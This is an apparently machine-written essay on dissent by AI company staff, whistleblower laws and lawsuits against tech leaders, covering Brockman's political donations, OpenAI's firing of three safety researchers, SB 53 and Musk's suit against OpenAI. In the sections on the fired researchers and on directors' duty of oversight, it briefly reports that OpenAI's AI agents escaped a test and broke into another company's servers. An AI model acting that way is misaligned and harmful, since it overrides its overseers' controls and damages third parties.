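Musk has lost the most from criticism by people who were still his colleagues. In 2017 he needed Sutskever and Brockman's agreement to take control of OpenAI. They objected, so he didn't get control, and he left the board five months later.

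## Dissent by current staff and protection for whistleblowers

Musk couldn't take control of OpenAI in 2017 without two colleagues' agreement. Most employees have no such veto over a leader. They can argue, refuse work, leak documents or quit, and the company can dismiss them for some of these actions.

### Where staff get their leverage

Few people know how to train the largest AI models, and competitors will hire those who do within days. A threat to resign is therefore believable, as OpenAI's board learned from the staff letter of November 2023. But staff hold most of this power as a group, because a company that may not survive losing 700 people would lose only some months of work if one researcher left. Staff are strongest when nearly all of them agree, which they seldom do about how much risk is acceptable.

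The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people to complain from inside. If an AI company's most worried safety researchers resign each year, the remaining team will probably raise fewer concerns, even if the risks have not fallen.

A public resignation can still get lawmakers' attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026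 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said that, within days, senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill largely in response to his resignation. However, Coxon objected to a race between companies and did not accuse either chief executive of personal misconduct.

Staff can also speak together without opposing their leaders. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter was safe for staff to sign because leaders like these also signed it, and it required nothing of OpenAI or Anthropic.

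Employees who criticise the founder risk being fired. In June 2022, SpaceX employees circulated an open letter that called Musk's behaviour on Twitter a distraction and an embarrassment, and asked the company to apply its conduct rules to everyone. SpaceX dismissed several of the people involved. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff that the letter had made colleagues feel pressured to sign something they disagreed with. In 2024 the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers who act together over their working conditions, accused SpaceX of illegally firing eight of the employees involved. The board dropped the case in early 2026, saying it had no jurisdiction over the company.

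An employee dismissed for dissent can lose unvested shares as well as her salary. If she receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years and the company dismisses her after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million. She has also promised to keep the company's secrets, so she may be unable to show anyone the documents that would prove her point. *Pacing the Frontier* states that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which would make their researchers easier to replace.

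### Greg Brockman's political donations

In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. The group had announced that the couple would give $50 million in total, with the second half due in 2026. It has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation, though it says it supports federal rules and opposes only those that would stifle innovation.

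Brockman said he gave the money in a personal capacity. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Both can be true, because the president of an AI company can spend his own money on a cause that also helps the company.

In May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's links to the super PAC Leading the Future. One of them described the tense meeting to Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI responded publicly on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), in which it said it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, did not direct Leading the Future, and had no "visibility into their operations". It added that no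 outside political group spoke for it. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC.

The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. Transformer also quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group, Build American AI. In May he had named OpenAI as one of his four funders, and he later said that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had funded any of these groups, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved. Federal filings support the denial for the super PAC, since they record $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman. Leamer may have been using the company's name for its president's money, in which case the distinction OpenAI was drawing for its staff meant little to someone the money was meant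 to support.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes him at greater length, including that he had been thinking about how to "turn the ship". He did not announce any of this publicly, and the New York Times revealed it on 30 September. Two days later, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credited the staff, drawing on internal Slack messages.

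The timing makes "forced" a little strong. The super PAC had told the Times to expect the second donation by the end of March, so it was already late when staff questioned Lehane in May. Brockman may have had doubts before the meeting. He also had another reason to stop, because the group was becoming a liability with voters and candidates. Still, he addressed his message to employees and said he was concerned about their distraction, which is better evidence of their influence than most such cases provide.

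Employees' donations to the other side became public a month after his message, so they can't explain it. In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it and said that four years of safety research could be wasted without rules that hold companies accountable. Three others gave $5,000 each. The total reflects how strongly one person felt more than how many of his colleagues agreed, and the Brockmans had given over a hundred times as much.

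Staff pressure probably helped keep $25 million out of the 2026 midterm elections. It also led OpenAI to state publicly whom the super PAC did not represent. After employees expressed disappointment at OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, the company dropped that support and endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. Transformer reported this sequence but did not establish that the employees' disappointment caused the change.

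Leading the Future kept Brockman's first $25 million. It had raised $75.8 million by the end of June, about a quarter less than it would have had with his second gift. It had already spent around $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and narrowly lost a congressional primary. Groups that favour safeguards spent more than twice as much supporting him, so money may not have decided the race. Brockman remained OpenAI's president. The company's statement affirmed that employees may give to political groups as individuals and made no exception for executives, so it would not stop him from giving the second $25 million if he changed his mind.

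Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the risk when an executive's giving overlaps with the company's interests. This seems right, and OpenAI's directors could require senior executives to tell the board about large political gifts on AI policy before making them. Brockman could still give, but he would have to explain himself to directors, who can discipline him, unlike his staff, who could only ask him to explain.

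Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode, took some encouragement from the employees' donations, which suggested to her that OpenAI's staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly. Cerón Uribe and his colleagues had attacked their president's political project under their own names. But the dismissals that autumn gave other employees a reason to be more cautious.

### The three safety researchers

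On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

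OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The next day OpenAI replied that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

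The three gave different accounts of what the company had told them:

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | Employee's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers, and worked with directors and senior executives |
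| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said he was told the reason for his firing verbally but never in writing. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, but it gave no details and did not link the firings to METR or the July incident. The researchers denied leaking information to the press about a less monitorable model design. They said there were rumours about a board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

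Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that all three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their joint letter, which is more careful, they call the dismissals abrupt and frightening for those who remain. They ask OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor what its models are doing, and set clear rules for working with other organisations, but they do not ask for their jobs back.

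OpenAI and the researchers disagree mainly over what the rules were. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say they followed the norms of the time and concede that the policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Someone could follow a team's norms and still break a written rule, particularly if managers had tolerated the practice for years. OpenAI could settle much of this by showing which rule each person broke, when that rule took effect, and whether anyone else had been dismissed for breaking it. Confidentiality is a fair reason to withhold the documents that the three allegedly mishandled, but not the rules.

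Wang's case differs from the others because she accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen. The questions are whether she did so by accident, which IT records should show, and whether dismissal was proportionate. If her account is accurate, the penalty looks very harsh for a mistake she reported herself. But outsiders have only one side's description of what happened, and OpenAI says the three committed several violations between them.

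Suspicion of OpenAI comes partly from the timing of the firings. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. Brockman then signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI fired the three employees two days later. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, and the article treats the firings as hypocrisy. But a company can welcome auditors and still control who tells them what. The sequence would be damning only if the fired employees had given METR information it was entitled to have.

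No court, regulator or outside investigator is known to have ruled on who is right. The researchers addressed their letter to people who could find out, including the safety and security committee that Zico Kolter chairs. The committee could ask for the investigation file and interview the three. A short public finding would do more to reassure OpenAI's staff than another statement from management.

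An earlier dismissal has the same problem of proof. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the difficulty of proving retaliation in such a case sends a message to everyone still at the company. It would do so even if OpenAI were telling the truth, because colleagues can't verify the company's account either.

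### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from retaliating against workers who report specified kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The laws differ in which workers and reports they cover, and a worker who misjudges either can legally be fired for reporting.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees |
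| New York's general whistleblower law, alongside the RAISE Act | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Lawsuit, reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, with its AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Set by national law; the employer must justify the dismissal |
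| The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | People who work for AI companies | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security | Superiors, federal agencies, Congress | Labor Department complaint, then a lawsuit; reinstatement and double back pay |

New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, imposes safety and reporting duties on the largest developers but has no whistleblower section. The state's general whistleblower law fills most of the gap. It already protects employees who warn of danger, and once RAISE is in force, it will also protect those who report violations of the act.

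European protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026. It is the broadest protection in the table because it covers going to the press under some conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public. It is also the hardest for most of these companies' staff to use. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but she would probably struggle to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

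American federal law leaves a large gap in protection for staff who report dangerous AI models. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects workers at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, a protection that Anthropic's staff gained in November 2026 and most of OpenAI's still lack. But a model can be dangerous without involving fraud or breaking any law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover such cases. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the amendment would also protect contractors. The proposals would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep these disputes private.

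Sayidali and her co-authors favour the federal standard because SB 53 protects safety warnings only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Their criticism is fair for the part of SB 53 about dangers, but they overlook the other part, which lets employees report a breach of the act however small the danger.

None of the American laws in the table lists independent evaluators among the people a worker may report to. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI had not authorised him to share, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect him, even if METR was the organisation best able to understand it. He would be in a stronger position if he had first raised the same concern with a superior and could show that OpenAI dismissed him for that report.

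### Reporting a chief executive under SB 53

An employee in California might learn that her chief executive told the board a new model had passed a safety review that was never finished. OpenAI's former directors made similar complaints about Altman. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would apply to her as follows.

Her employer must be a frontier developer, meaning it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The biggest laboratories qualify, but a start-up might not. Her job must also include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That covers a researcher who tests models for their ability to help make weapons, but probably not the assistant who prepared the board's slides, although she may be the only person who saw the false claim. The assistant would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law,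 which covers all employees but only for reports of suspected lawbreaking.

The hardest step is fitting the complaint into the statute, which doesn't list lying to a board. She could argue that the unfinished review created a specific and substantial danger. She would then need reasonable cause to believe that the model could contribute to a catastrophe of the size the act describes, for instance through a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. If the missing tests were about whether the model gives bad medical advice, she would probably fail.

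Her better argument is that the company broke SB 53. The act requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the framework requires a completed review before release, and the company released the model without one, she can report that breach. She needs only reasonable cause to believe it happened, not proof. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but nobody knows whether a court would apply that ban to something a chief executive told directors in private.

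So she should report the missing review first and the lie second. If the company had finished the review and the chief executive had only misled the board about the results, the company might still have fully followed its framework. The directors would want to know about the deception at least as much as about a missing review, but SB 53 might not protect the person who told them.

The act protects reports to her manager but not to a journalist. Her manager may work for the person she is accusing, so it is safer to tell the attorney general or use the anonymous internal channel that the act requires large developers to provide. The company must update her every month on what it has done. It must also share such reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. This exception is the law's most useful provision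 for holding leaders to account, because it gives directors a source of information that doesn't pass through the chief executive.

It has two weaknesses, though: three months is long enough to release a model, and the exception covers only the accused. At Anthropic, a report accusing Dario Amodei would still go to his sister Daniela, the company's president and a director, and at OpenAI one accusing Altman would still go to Brockman. Either might handle it properly, but an employee who isn't sure of that may decide not to write it.

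If the company dismisses her, she can sue and ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. To meet this demanding standard, a company in OpenAI's position would have to produce its investigation instead of describing it as thorough. But the lawsuit would be about her job. SB 53 gives her no way to make the board question the chief executive, and any penalty for breaking the framework would fall on the company.

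### The companies' own policies

A company's whistleblowing policy can promise staff more than the law requires. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared seven developers in its AI Safety Index, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full, and the institute noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its restrictive exit agreements. Publication is a low standard, since a company could publish a bad policy or follow a good one privately. But if a policy is unpublished, employees can't compare it with those of other companies before they accept a job, and outsiders can't tell when the company breaks it.

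OpenAI's policy lets staff raise concerns through managers, lawyers or an anonymous hotline, and affirms their right to go to government agencies. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches anonymously to its responsible scaling officer, or to the board if the report was about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, which goes further than OpenAI's policy. However, the officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, so a complaint about the founders would by default have gone to one of them.

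xAI's framework of August 2025 was briefer, and mentioned protection for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX must have confidential channels for complaints about accounting, as all listed American companies do, but nothing in that requirement is specific to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. The signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about severe risks from their models. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

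These policies deal mainly with formal complaints, but much safety work consists of ordinary conversations with outside researchers. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns did little to help Korbak and Balesni, who say they were doing their jobs. They needed a written rule on what they could tell an evaluator and who had to approve it. If OpenAI had such a rule, publishing it would be the easiest way to show that its policies were as clear as it says.

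## Lawsuits against leaders and directors

An employee who sues under SB 53 sues her employer, usually to get her job back, but other plaintiffs can sue the leader himself. If their case reaches discovery, he has to hand over his emails and answer the opposing lawyers' questions under oath, and a judge who finds against him can order him to pay. Few suits get that far, because a judge can dismiss a suit because of who filed it or when, without considering whether the accusation is true.

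### Who can sue, and for what

| Plaintiff | Typical complaint | Who receives any money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shareholder, on the company's behalf | A director or officer was disloyal, or ignored wrongdoing | The company |
| Shareholders, for themselves | A leader's false statements moved the share price | Shareholders who traded |
| A donor | A charity broke the terms of a gift | The charity |
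| A co-founder or investor | Somebody broke a contract | That co-founder or investor |
| Anyone the leader has harmed | Harassment, defamation, injury | That person |

A derivative suit is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. If a chief executive makes his company overpay a supplier that he partly owns, the company has suffered the loss, so it receives any money the suit recovers. The shareholder who sued gains only a tiny rise in the value of her shares.

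Shareholders who lost money by trading on false statements can sue on their own behalf, usually as a group. In March 2026 a jury in San Francisco found that Musk had defrauded Twitter's investors in 2022 by threatening to back out of buying the company. He is appealing an order that mostly upheld the verdict (Mealey's, *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case*, 2026). He argues that the investors never proved his announcement caused the fall in Twitter's share price (The News International, *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court*, 2026).

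Co-founders mostly sue over ownership. Eduardo Saverin, who started Facebook with Zuckerberg, fought the company in court after it issued new shares that shrank his stake. They settled privately, and Facebook recognised him as a co-founder.

Individuals have sued leaders over their private lives, as Altman's sister did, and over their companies' products. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman. They alleged that Altman, despite objections from safety staff, had rushed out the model their son used. OpenAI denied causing the death and said the chatbot had repeatedly urged the boy to seek help.

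Nobody can sue a leader simply for running an AI company recklessly. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors weigh profit against the public purpose, but Delaware law requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Investors with $2 million in Anthropic shares could therefore bring such a case, while at OpenAI, valued at $852 billion in May 2026, they would need about $17 billion in shares. Either suit would probably fail, because directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, they have no personal interest in it, and some person of sound judgement would approve of it.

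### Hurdles for shareholders

In a derivative suit, a shareholder tries to sue on the company's behalf, which is normally the board's decision. She must therefore ask the directors to sue or show that asking would be pointless. To judge whether asking would be pointless, Delaware courts consider separately whether each director profited from the alleged wrong, is likely to be liable for it, or depends on someone who profited or is likely to be liable. The suit continues only if at least half the directors meet at least one of these conditions.

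The leading case on this test is *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). After Facebook dropped a plan to issue non-voting shares that would have let Zuckerberg sell stock without losing control, a union pension fund sued to make the directors repay what the plan had cost. The fund lost because it could not show that enough directors were disqualified from deciding whether the company should sue.

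A plaintiff who gets past the board must also overcome the lenient business judgment rule and, usually, a liability waiver. Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. Since 2022, charters have been able to protect senior officers too, but not against derivative suits. A charter cannot remove liability for disloyalty or bad faith, so plaintiffs have to accuse directors of those even when incompetence seems more likely.

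A founder whom a court finds disloyal can lose his board seat as well as money. Delaware's courts may then remove him as a director if he acted in bad faith and the company would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. This is one of the few lawful ways to remove Zuckerberg from Meta's board against his will. He would still hold most of the votes, though, and the directors he elected could keep him as chief executive.

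### Musk's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders, so Musk sued as a donor in August 2024. He had given about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent, according to the January 2026 ruling that sent his case to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

Musk first had to show that a donor could sue. Traditionally, only a state attorney general could enforce the terms of a charitable gift, because the donor has given the money away and disappointed supporters could otherwise harass charities with lawsuits. In a motion for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. It also argued that he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own whatever the donor pays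 in. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that California lets the person who creates a charitable trust enforce it, and that giving through an intermediary doesn't forfeit that right. Some lawyers had expected a different ruling, including Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School, who told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company.

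Judge Gonzalez Rogers found it harder to decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust. A donation for a charity's general purposes doesn't create one, but a donation for a specific purpose can. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay open source and nonprofit. She called the question a "toss-up" when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

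Musk's best documentary evidence was Greg Brockman's private notes. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about it. In November Brockman wrote that they couldn't tell Musk they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert without Musk. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the notes out of context. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read them as evidence of an intention to deceive, but at that stage she had to interpret the evidence in Musk's favour. The notes can also be read as Brockman talking himself out of a deception, and OpenAI did not announce a for-profit arm until March 2019, a year after Musk left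 its board.

### What Musk asked for and how OpenAI answered

At trial, Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation of breaching a charitable trust. He accused the same three and OpenAI's for-profit company of unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping with the breach. The fraud claims that Brockman's notes would have supported most directly survived the January ruling but did not go to the jury.

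Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and unwind OpenAI's restructuring. He also sought up to $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, or $150 billion, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Either sum is at least 3,500 times what he donated, though he asked for the money to go to the nonprofit, not to himself. His expert had reached such figures by attributing 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions.

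According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI's defence was that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he couldn't have control. The founders' emails from 2017 support the claim about control. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) had accused Musk of making it "his project to take down OpenAI" while he built a competitor. OpenAI also argued that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. The unclean hands doctrine denies a court's help to someone who has behaved badly in the same affair.

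The judge kept some publicly reported information from the jury. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers barred OpenAI from telling jurors that two attorneys general had not objected to the restructuring, or that WilmerHale had investigated Altman's dismissal, because either would have needed a small trial of its own. She excluded a Wall Street Journal article about the dismissal because its author wasn't there to be questioned. She also barred questions about Musk's possible ketamine use, for which OpenAI had no other evidence, but allowed questions about xAI and about his relationship with Shivon Zilis.

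### The time limit

Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. The period starts when a person learns of the wrong or has good reason to look into it. Since he sued in August 2024, the trust claim failed if either was true of him before August 2021.

OpenAI had plenty of evidence that Musk knew about its for-profit arm. Altman sent him draft terms for it in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but when the press reported on the new arm, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

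In response, Finet reports in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, Musk testified that investors' returns were capped, that Altman kept reassuring him, and that he understood what had happened only in 2022, when he learned that Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion. But the cap was more than $250 billion, and OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk either fact.

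But a person can have reason to investigate long before knowing everything, and Musk had said under oath that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017. Stronger evidence that Altman had deceived him from early on therefore made it harder for Musk to explain why he had waited to sue.

### The verdict and the questions it left open

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims were filed too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026).

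The court therefore never decided whether Altman was honest, whether anyone had promised Musk anything, or whether a charity had been wronged. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* explains that the jurors' two findings about timing took them straight to the verdict form's signature line, so they skipped every question about liability and about Musk's own conduct.

The jurors found only that Musk's suit against OpenAI was filed too late, but both sides have claimed more. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found the suit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI*. Musk wrote that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

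Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would take it to the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). He will probably struggle there, because appeals judges seldom overturn a jury's finding of fact, such as when someone knew something. Other parts of the case were still pending in the summer. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) describes a July order that could let his competition claims go forward, though the judge had sounded sceptical of them. OpenAI is countersuing Musk for unfair competition.

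Time limits on lawsuits are justified because memories fade and people come to rely on arrangements that nobody has challenged. By 2024, thousands of employees and investors had relied on a structure that Musk had known about in outline for five years. It is less clear that the public should lose a charity's assets because one donor sued late. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a claim, so the verdict binds Musk but not the state.

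### What the evidence was worth

Musk's suit made public Sutskever's deposition, Murati's 2022 memo and the list of Altman's shareholdings. OpenAI published none of this material when it reviewed Altman's dismissal. Altman and Brockman also had to explain themselves in public and under oath, which their board had never required. Nobody ruled on their explanations, and the suit did not remove Altman.

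The record is also selective, because lawyers trying to win chose which of thousands of emails to show, and neither side had a reason to include routine ones. It embarrassed Musk as well. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, described it as dirty laundry that might hurt both sides' reputations.

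Hardly anyone but Musk could have brought this case against OpenAI to trial. It took almost two years, needed a plaintiff who could pay for it, and reached a jury partly because he had given so much, so early, and had put his wishes in writing. Someone who gave OpenAI $500 in 2016 would have had the same grievance but no realistic prospect of a trial.

### The duty of oversight

Directors can also breach their duties by doing nothing. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware judge William Allen wrote that they must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Later rulings added that they must not ignore the system's warnings. The plaintiff has to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. Bad judgement isn't enough, which is why Allen thought this might be the hardest claim in company law to win.

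Courts have been more receptive when the neglected risk was central to the business. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no regular way of hearing about food safety. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's board would need a regular way of hearing about dangerous behaviour in its models. The quarterly reports that SB 53 requires would help, and would also record what the directors knew. Directors would probably be safe from liability if they investigated an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, even if their remedy failed, but they would risk liability if they read about five such incidents and never discussed any.

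Until 2023, it was unsettled whether officers, like directors, owed a duty of oversight. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its head of human resources under Steve Easterbrook, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that officers have no such duty. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that they do within the area they manage, which for a chief executive is the whole company. He also held that an officer who sexually harasses staff acts in bad faith and so breaches the duty of loyalty, which no charter can waive.

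Laster had to assume for that ruling that the allegations were true, and he dismissed the suit five weeks later, before anyone could test them. The shareholders had no viable claim against the directors, so the board was free to decide whether to sue Fairhurst.

Under the ruling, shareholders of a founder-led company can, in principle, sue a leader over how he treats his staff. The ruling probably wouldn't cover a consensual affair. The plaintiff would still have to show that at least half the board couldn't be trusted to decide whether to sue, which is easiest at companies where the founder picks the directors.

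### Musk's pay at Tesla

In 2018 Tesla granted Musk options on about 12% of the company, which he would earn in stages as its market value and sales grew. Tesla met every target, and the package was worth up to $56 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued on behalf of the company and its shareholders.

Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick struck down Musk's Tesla pay package in January 2024. She found that Musk had controlled the process although he held only about 22% of the shares, that the directors negotiating with him were too close to him, and that Tesla had misinformed shareholders about both before they voted. Shareholders approved the package again by a wide margin that June, but McCormick ruled that the second vote could not reinstate it.

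In December 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court restored Musk's stock options. It reasoned that cancelling them left him unpaid for six years of work, and that no court could return both sides to their 2018 positions. It awarded Tesla's side $1 in damages. The justices disagreed about whether Musk and the directors had done wrong, so they decided the appeal on the remedy alone.

The case changed the law more than it changed Musk's behaviour. A month before he won, Tesla's shareholders had approved a new package worth up to $1 trillion. Delaware's 2025 amendments treat a shareholder without a majority as controlling only if he has at least a third of the votes and runs the company. Musk, with 22%, would fall outside that definition.

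### The settlement at Meta

Meta shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other current and former directors of letting Facebook break a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. They wanted the defendants to repay more than $8 billion in fines and costs. This included a $5 billion penalty imposed in 2019 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. The shareholders also alleged that the board had agreed to an excessive fine to spare Zuckerberg from being named personally. The defendants denied the allegations.

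The case was unusual because it survived for seven years and reached trial in July 2025. The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified. Meta was to receive $190 million, an amount that became public only in November. That is a very large sum for an oversight case, but only a little over 2% of what the plaintiffs asked for.

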